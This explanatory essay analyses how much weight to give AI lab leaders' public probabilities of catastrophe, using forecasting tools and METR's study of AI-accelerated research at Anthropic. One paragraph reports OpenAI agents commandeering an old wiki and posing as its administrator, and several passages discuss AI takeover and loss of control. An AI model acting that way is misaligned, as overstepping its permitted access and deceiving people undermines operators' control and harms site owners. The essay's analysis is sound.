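# How Much Weight to Give AI Lab Leaders' Stated Probabilities of Catastrophe

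## What AI lab leaders have said, and how to read a stated probability

Some leaders and staff at the leading AI companies have publicly estimated the probability that their technology will end in catastrophe, with answers ranging from "above zero" to 25% or more. For years these figures circulated mainly among researchers. They reached a mass audience in the week of 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

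Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half. Alignment science is research into making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "AI could kill all humans", adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

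Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and the exchange came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Other employees joined in, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that he did not know his own probability of "literal extinction" but saw several ways AI could go poorly for humanity. By the weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the industry should slow down, warning that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported both remarks and said "no one knows" how reasonable the fears of a cataclysm are.

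Hubinger is an insider, someone whose position gives access to relevant facts that the public lacks. An outside forecaster who has put the same event at 1%, using only public information, has to decide how far to move when Hubinger says more than 10%. Insiders see unreleased models and internal test results, but they also have money, reputations and beliefs at stake. Before weighing an insider's probability, the forecaster has to work out what event it refers to, which takes some effort with these statements.

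### The record, speaker by speaker

Most of the figures are answers to a question about "p(doom)". The phrase began as shorthand on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines it as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but many speakers use it more loosely.

On 17 September 2025, the journalist Jim VandeHei asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom) number. Amodei replied, "I really hate that term," then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). The two figures add up to 100%, leaving no probability for outcomes in between, so they look more like a rough division of the future into good and bad than an estimate of extinction.

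Amodei had also given a range of 10–25%, and he returned to it in a Bloomberg interview in June 2026. The published summary of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the event as "civilizational collapse" and adds that Amodei thinks Anthropic's actions lower the probability more than they raise it. A newsletter about the same film, The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*, quotes him as saying "25% is too high". The wording suggests that he was agreeing with the interviewer, who had remarked that nobody would board a plane with those odds. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In September 2026 he told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that "We need to slow down". That was a stronger view about pace, but the June range still appears to be his latest number.

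Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has changed both the probability he states and the event it refers to. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has compiled leaders' statements by company. It reports that Musk told US senators in September 2023 that there was "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all", and that at a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10–20%. The later figure may not mean he had become more alarmed, since far more futures count as going bad than as everyone dying. By July 2025 Musk was saying that "most likely it'll be good", which is consistent with either statement.

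Altman has avoided numbers, though his tone has shifted considerably. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us", and in a 2025 essay he expected the arrival of superintelligence to feel "impressive but manageable". When the question came up again in July 2026, he declined to give a figure. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) paraphrases him as thinking AI probably won't kill everyone, without ruling it out. Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026) reports that six weeks later he named "two ways AI progress could go very badly".

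Google's leaders have also described the risk without giving a number. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AI, like nuclear energy, "could also be terribly destructive". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman the same year that he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contained no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it. In 2024, however, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called such concerns "complete B.S."

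Paul Christiano gave three different numbers in about a week. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned. At that point he described the risk without giving a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

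In November, Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. According to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026), he also gave "maybe 20 percent" for a broader event within one year, in which AI prevents a listener from living normally because the listener is dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage.

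On a podcast published on 16 November, the host asked Christiano about the near-term risk of AI takeover. He answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, noted that he stressed he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. Asked what had changed his view, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

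Geoffrey Hinton often appears beside these speakers, but he is a former insider who left Google in 2023. He shared a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI. Axios puts his estimate of the probability of human extinction at 10–20%. On 9 September 2026 he told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable figure.

| Date | Speaker and role | Event | Horizon | Number | Occasion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
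| Sept 2023 | Elon Musk, founder of xAI | AI "will kill us all" | None | "Above zero" | Remarks to US senators | Future of Life Institute |
| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI "goes bad" | None | 10–20% | Summit in Saudi Arabia | Future of Life Institute |
| 2025 | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | AI proves "terribly destructive" | None | No number | Interview with *Time* | Future of Life Institute |
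| 2025 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google | "P(doom) scenarios" | None | No number; "pretty high" | Lex Fridman's podcast | Axios |
| 17 Sept 2025 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | Axios conference in Washington | Axios |
| June 2026 | Dario Amodei | Civilizational collapse | None in the summary | 10–25%, repeating an earlier range | Bloomberg interview | *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* |
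| July 2026 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | AI wipes out humanity | None | Declined; "probably" not | Public remarks | TMZ |
| 8 Sept 2026 | Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% | Post on X | Zeteo |
| 9 Sept 2026 | Geoffrey Hinton, former insider (Google until 2023) | Human extinction | None in the report | 10% "reasonable" (paraphrase); earlier 10–20% | BBC *Newsnight* | Zeteo |
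| 9 Nov 2026 | Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board | AI takeover, if development runs at full speed | Three years | "Something like a coin flip" | Hinton Lectures, Toronto | Wells |
| Nov 2026 | Paul Christiano | Listener dead, enslaved or harmed in the disruption | One year | "Maybe 20 percent" | Hinton Lectures, Toronto | Wilkins |
| 16 Nov 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI takeover | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | Patel |

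### Why the numbers do not line up

We can't use the numbers in the table to rank the speakers from calm to alarmed, because they refer to different events. Amodei's 25% is higher than the figure from Hubinger, his own employee, but Amodei was talking about things going really badly and Hubinger about extinction. Things could also go really badly through a permanent dictatorship or a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. A broad event is always at least as probable as any narrower event it includes, so we can infer little from Amodei's 25% about his probability of extinction except that it is no higher than that. It could be 24% or 1%. Below, "catastrophe" means whatever bad outcome a speaker has in mind, from mass death to extinction, so its meaning has to be specified each time.

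Takeover is another distinct event. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in one, but he counts the loss of human self-government as a disaster even if everybody lives. His definition also excludes some routes to mass death that other speakers may include, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen. His figures are consistent when the events are treated separately. Within a single year he gives about 10% for takeover and about 20% for a wider class of harms, which should have the higher probability.

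Horizons cause as much trouble. A chance of 10% over ten years and a chance of 10% over one year are very different claims, and the easiest way to compare them is to convert both into a yearly rate. Suppose the danger is the same every year, and call the yearly probability r. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − r, and through ten years with probability (1 − r)^10. Hubinger's figure, taken at its minimum of 10%, makes that ten-year survival probability 0.90:

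(1 − r)^10 = 0.90, so r = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

That is about 1% a year. Christiano's 10% for the next year is roughly ten times as high, though it refers to takeover, not extinction. If his rate held for a decade, the cumulative risk would be 1 − 0.90^10, or about 65%. Amodei did not specify a time horizon for his 25%, so converting it to an annual rate requires guessing one. The rate would be about 2.8% a year over ten years, or about 0.4% a year over the 75 years to the end of the century.

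Assuming a constant risk makes these estimates easier to compare, but probably none of the speakers believes the risk is constant. Hubinger worries about superintelligence, so his risk is presumably concentrated around the time he expects it to arrive. Christiano told his Toronto audience that much of the three-year risk lay in the later part of the period.

Retelling can change an estimate's time horizon, even when the original stated it clearly. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes him correctly but a few lines later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", perhaps borrowing the date from Coxon's "end of the decade". If that means the end of 2030, the same 10% now covers a little over four years, and the yearly rate rises from about 1% to about 2.4%. Wilkins attaches Christiano's coin flip to "the next year or so", where Wells has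 three years. Retelling can also change the event being estimated. In September 2026, Axios put Musk's "as high as 20%" directly after Hinton's estimate of extinction, as if both had answered the same question, although Musk's 2024 words were that AI "goes bad". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* attached Hubinger's number to the word "could", which makes it a claim about what AI will be capable of, when he almost certainly meant a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone.

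Some statements also carry an "if". In September Christiano wrote that if companies build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects "we will permanently lose control of it". That sounds close to certainty, and it is, but only about the world in which they build it that way. An unconditional probability has to include the chance that the condition comes true:

P(takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover, given superintelligence) + P(no superintelligence) × P(takeover, given none)

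In his podcast interview, Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and about 10% for takeover in the same year. If takeover requires superintelligence, these numbers imply at least a 30% chance of takeover given that superintelligence arrives within the year (10% divided by one third). The chance would be higher if he thinks a slowdown is possible, because superintelligence within the year would then be less likely than one third. He can therefore say 10%, 30% and "a coin flip" in the same month without contradicting himself, and a journalist could quote any of the three.

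The statements without numbers are even harder to interpret. Altman's reported view that AI "probably" won't kill everyone fits any probability of extinction below one half. Christiano used "high risk" to mean about 50% on the fastest path. It is unclear what probability Pichai meant by "pretty high".

*Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a Simon Fraser University chart that accompanies an academic book on extinction risk, warns readers to compare the estimates with caution because their conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary. Like most such lists, the chart still puts them all on one scale from 0 to 100%.

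### What a probability means for something that happens once

A stated probability is a number a person gives for how likely an event is. An insurer can base its figure for house fires on a count of past fires, but no such record exists for superintelligence, so a stated probability of catastrophe expresses judgement. Axios suggests that inside a lab a p(doom) of 10% "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", while the public hears it as a safety engineer's assessment of an aircraft. The difference doesn't matter for a single bet at those odds, but it matters a great deal for how firmly to hold the number, because a 10% that means "I can't rule it out" should change a lot when good evidence arrives.

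Judgements of this kind can still be good or bad, and the usual test is calibration, which is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if it rains on about one in ten of the occasions when they say 10%. The test needs a lot of forecasts. If 100 independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the number that happen will often vary by chance anywhere from 7 to 13. With only ten such events, there is a 35% chance that none will happen.

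Good forecasting also takes more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take a coat. Good forecasters also give higher probabilities on days when it rains than on days when it doesn't. A superforecaster is a generalist who has shown this kind of accuracy over many questions in forecasting tournaments, usually on politics, economics and world events. Superforecasters are therefore a natural comparison for AI insiders, who have special access that superforecasters lack but no record of accuracy on catastrophe.

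No such record can exist for extinction, and a single outcome would not settle whose probability was better anyway. One outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Suppose humanity is still here in 2036. Hubinger, who said 10%, gave that result a 90% chance, and a sceptic who said 1% gave it 99%. Ten years of survival would therefore favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.90). It would take about 25 independent tests of the same kind, all with the same result, to favour the sceptic by ten to one. A catastrophe would favour Hubinger by ten to one after a single test, but nobody would be left to record it.

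A forecast is even harder to test when it depends on a condition. Christiano's 50% estimate applies only if development runs at full speed. If governments and companies slow down, perhaps because they listened to him, the absence of a catastrophe in 2029 won't show whether he was right.

The 1.1 and the ten in that comparison are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is, and it is the standard tool for working out how far evidence should shift an opinion. Suppose a neighbour with a good weather app carries an umbrella on 60% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. Seeing the umbrella has a likelihood ratio of three in favour of rain. If the chance of rain seemed to be 20% beforehand, the odds were one to four. Multiplying by three gives odds of three to four, which is a probability of about 43%. If the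 neighbour carried an umbrella every day, the ratio would be one, and seeing the umbrella should not change the estimate.

An insider's stated probability is evidence in the same sense. Its weight for an outside forecaster depends on how much more likely Hubinger would be to post "more than 10%" in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. That in turn depends on what he can see from inside Anthropic and whether he would have written the same thing regardless.

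## The view that insiders deserve extra weight

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks warnings like Hubinger's should have changed outsiders' views a great deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he argued that people with secret information were "already shouting from the rooftops" that it was grim, so outsiders could have inferred roughly what the information was from how those people reacted.

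The case for giving insiders extra weight combines three claims. Insiders see unreleased models, internal incidents and the speed of research. People at rival companies and people who have left describe the same fear. Insiders may also say less in public than they believe in private. If all three claims are true, a forecaster should treat Hubinger's "more than 10%" as more like a lower bound than an exaggeration.

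### What insiders can see

TechSpot (2026) reported that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI designs a better one. Coxon told CNN much the same. The private information most relevant to their forecasts is therefore how much AI already speeds up AI research inside the companies.

Outsiders got their best look at a lab's internal records between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when Anthropic let staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, study its own. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed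 about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) noted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of these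 assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

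Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR disclosed that the company had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for future access. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

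People who would give insiders extra weight can point to the redactions, because employees can see the evidence that METR thought most telling and outside forecasters can't. The unreleased models alone make a difference. Mowshowitz observed that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but that the internal models' scores rule this out.

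Insiders also hear about accidents first. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) described how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some of them posed as the site's administrator. OpenAI disclosed the incident in September 2026 but had apparently known about it for months.

This kind of knowledge can shift a forecast by years. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, doubted that Anthropic's models had sped up its staff's work fourfold and guessed that the speedup was about 1.55 times. Believing the fourfold figure would have moved the researcher's median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3. An employee who could tell which figure was right could therefore choose between forecasts more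 than two and a half years apart.

Outsiders do seem to have underestimated the speed-up. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

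Cotra also showed that doubling overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, algorithms would have to contribute three to raise the total from two to four. Cotra put the required speed-up in algorithms at two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, the boost to labour has to be the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because good ideas also get harder to find.

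Anthropic's staff had given a similar number in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa reported that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure of ten is also loose, because it comes from a simple model with guessed inputs. Still, the staff's claim, which might have sounded like boasting, is roughly what METR's estimate would require.

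Some people worked out part of what insiders know without any inside access. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Colleagues at METR disagreed. Mowshowitz has no inside access either, and the November findings changed his views only slightly because he had already made his big revisions. His case suggests that an outsider who reads closely can learn a good part of what insiders know.

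People with full access to the evidence don't all agree on what it shows, either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own staff had not agreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The larger problem is that a probability of extinction depends on more than research speed. Suppose the outside forecaster's 1% over ten years is the product of three estimates: a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives in that time, a 25% chance that its developers then fail to align it, and a 20% chance that everyone dies if they fail.

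0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.01

If METR's findings persuade the forecaster to triple the chance that superintelligence arrives, to 60%, their probability of catastrophe rises to 3%. Even certainty that it will arrive gives only 5%, half of Hubinger's minimum. To get to 10%, the forecaster also has to change their mind about alignment or about how governments, armies and the public would cope with an out-of-control system. Hubinger has expertise in alignment, but working at Anthropic gives him no obvious advantage in predicting how society would cope.

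Someone who sides with Hubinger can reply that speed also raises the other two chances, because developers have less time to test their systems and governments have less time to react. Raising each to 40% gives 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.40, or 9.6%, which is almost his figure. That argument is reasonable, but it is about institutions under time pressure, and anyone can assess it without seeing unreleased models.

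### Agreement across companies

The replies to Coxon's resignation came from people at three companies that compete for staff and customers, so their worry is less likely to reflect the mood of a single office.

Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers" and wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and said it had been "literally my day job to think about how to stop that". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a safe path at the current "frankly terrifying pace". Drake Thomas of Anthropic responded to the charge that the warnings were marketing by offering to give up his shares in the company for a 1%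 better chance of survival. Zeteo collected all four posts.

These people plainly mean what they say, and their companies would gain nothing by coordinating such a message. But there are reasons to count them as fewer than four separate witnesses. They replied to the same thread within about two days, and each could see what the others had written. They also move between the same few employers. Coxon went from OpenAI to Anthropic, Wang went from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Christiano, who backed the warning that week, wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, as Chivers noted. If one essay or one persuasive colleague convinced several of them years ago, their agreement now is only slightly stronger evidence than the opinion of one of them.

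Many insiders also chose their jobs because they were already worried. Turner was paid to think about how to prevent a disaster, and people who expect no disaster rarely apply for that kind of work. A fear that someone had before taking the job is not evidence about what they saw there. A forecaster learns more from an insider who changes their mind after seeing something new, as Christiano seems to have done this autumn when AI systems began producing hundreds of mathematical results.

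Zeteo's list is also limited because it included only people raising the alarm. Colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong, or who hadn't thought about it much, had less reason to post and wouldn't have been listed if they had. Coxon himself wrote that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well. Of the people quoted here from that week's replies, only Hubinger gave a probability. Their agreement is good evidence that serious worry is common among technical staff at these companies, but much weaker evidence that the probability of catastrophe is 10% rather than, for example, 3%.

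### The gap between public and private estimates

Coxon also wrote in his thread that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. He thought senior employees were more worried than junior ones. If he is right, a forecaster who takes published probabilities at face value will arrive at an estimate that is too low.

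This is hearsay. Coxon named nobody and gave no private number to compare with a public one, so a forecaster who believes him still doesn't know how much to add. According to TechSpot, he joined Anthropic in July 2026 after three years at OpenAI, so he had only about two months to hear its executives talk. Hubinger replied "Jacob is correct here" to the post that made the claim, but he went on to confirm only that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, not that executives tone it down. People can also overstate their fears among friends who share them, so the private version isn't necessarily more accurate.

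There is better evidence of a gap in Anthropic's published documents. The company's August 2026 risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

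The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In Cotra's summary, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold, and said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had done so, citing what it expected from future models.

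METR had found a similar weakness in the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion and had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially at an earlier stage. Twice in one year, METR thought Anthropic's published account of research speed was more reassuring than the evidence justified.

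That is a reason to adjust the company's public statements about research speed upwards, but it doesn't carry over easily to probabilities of catastrophe. The private August report was not simply more alarming than the public one, since Anthropic also wrote there that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR saw no such gap on danger itself, and after reading the private version it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Individual leaders were hardly playing down the danger by the autumn. Amodei called for a slowdown in September and gave AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern.

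An anonymous survey of staff at several companies could test Coxon's claim directly. Respondents would need to give a probability of a defined event by a fixed date, and they would have to include people who never post about the subject. The staff surveys that METR examined were about productivity, and the Slack polls were not anonymous, because employees voted with emoji reactions that colleagues can trace to a name. METR found the survey in the February report weak even as a measure of productivity, citing its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Getting them from the same employees about human extinction would be harder still, since employees can at least compare their guesses about productivity with the work they finish.

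## The view that their numbers should be marked down

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, ten weeks after Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and that the price closed 17% higher on the first day. The warnings hadn't put investors off, and some critics think they helped the sale.

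Critics who want to mark down insiders' numbers can point to more than financial incentives. People who fear AI are unusually likely to take jobs in AI safety, so their fear may come more from the views they arrived with than from what they found in their work. Forecasters with nothing at stake have also mostly given far lower probabilities.

### Whether fear sells

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies raising hundreds of billions of dollars need to be selling something extraordinary, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Serazio thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and calls the fears of Coxon and Amodei part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

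The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, says a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone screams that AI will kill us all. Richard Seymour made a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He added that the danger also gives the companies a reason to build, on the reasoning that if conscientious people don't develop the technology, worse people will.

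All three complain that the insiders' warnings help the companies, even when the insiders are sincere. None of them accuses the insiders of lying. Marcus thinks Coxon was well placed to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say.

Warnings could also lead to rules that hurt competitors. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided its global peers agreed to slow down and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". Anthropic would give up nothing under those conditions until rivals accepted them, and a general slowdown might suit whichever company was ahead at the time.

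These are plausible motives, but the critics offer little evidence that the warnings brought in money. Investment in AI grew for years while the models were getting much better, and that improvement would have attracted capital with or without talk of extinction. Serazio's own research points the other way. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, with AI presented as able to do things like organise a book club. Investors and job applicants may respond to a different message, however.

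If predictions of extinction were good for business, the largest technology companies should have made them too. Most of their leaders have played the risk down, with Musk the main exception. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human abilities. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said the same year that AI was much more likely to save humanity than destroy it. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on and has probably gained more from the boom than any other, yet he compared the technology to a microwave oven.

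A defender of the motive argument can answer that a new company has different needs from an established one. Altman's record fits that explanation fairly well. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when OpenAI had a hugely popular product, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Warning of danger may have helped him raise money and recruit, then become awkward once he had customers, though he may also have changed his mind.

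Amodei doesn't fit the pattern, because he became more alarmed in public as his company was preparing to sell shares. If a theory can explain his alarm and Altman's reassurance equally well, it doesn't predict much about what lab leaders will say.

The evidence on regulation is mixed too. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill. If OpenAI and Google had warned about extinction to get rules that burdened smaller rivals, we would expect them to have supported the bill.

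Speaking out also carries risks. Marcus described a campaign against Coxon after he resigned, which included false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic and a thread calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, so it wasn't punishing the companies for quoting odds of catastrophe, but public alarm about AI makes such inquiries more likely.

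Drake Thomas's offer to give up his Anthropic shares for a slightly better chance of survival probably reflects how he feels, but it is weaker evidence because nobody can accept it. Hubinger was still working at Anthropic three weeks after his post, which suggests that employees there face little penalty for giving a frank number.

How much a motive should matter depends on how likely the person would be to speak out even if no catastrophe were coming. Suppose the outside forecaster who starts at 1% thinks an insider would speak out with a probability of 60% if a catastrophe were coming and 20% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is three, so hearing the insider speak out should raise the forecaster's estimate to about 2.9%. If publicity and worried colleagues would raise the 20% to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2 and the estimate rises only to about 1.2%.

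It stays at or above 1% in both cases. If a witness has something to gain, that is a reason to ignore part of the testimony, but it doesn't make the opposite true. The forecaster has to treat Huang's microwave remark the same way, since the head of Nvidia would have good commercial reasons to sound relaxed whatever the truth was.

### What Anthropic told investors

Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how Anthropic's lawyers would word "we might cause the end of civilization" as a risk factor. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, on a form called an S-1, that describes the risks to investors. On 28 September, Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) described a draft of Anthropic's. Anthropic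 made the document public on 26 October.

The most quoted phrase from Anthropic's SEC filing is that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed the full sentence, which is much more guarded. Anthropic wrote that people inside the company, along with outside researchers, regulators and others, had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks if it lacked appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. It singled out systems that people misuse or weaponize, or that operate with a high degree of autonomy.

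Anthropic told investors only that other people and some of its own staff were worried, and that the danger depended on a failure of safeguards. The sentence contains no probability or date, and "catastrophic or existential" could cover anything from a very bad accident to extinction. The other passages that journalists quoted don't contain a probability either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, mentioned Amodei's 10–25% alongside the company's warning, but that figure is Amodei's personal one and comes from elsewhere.

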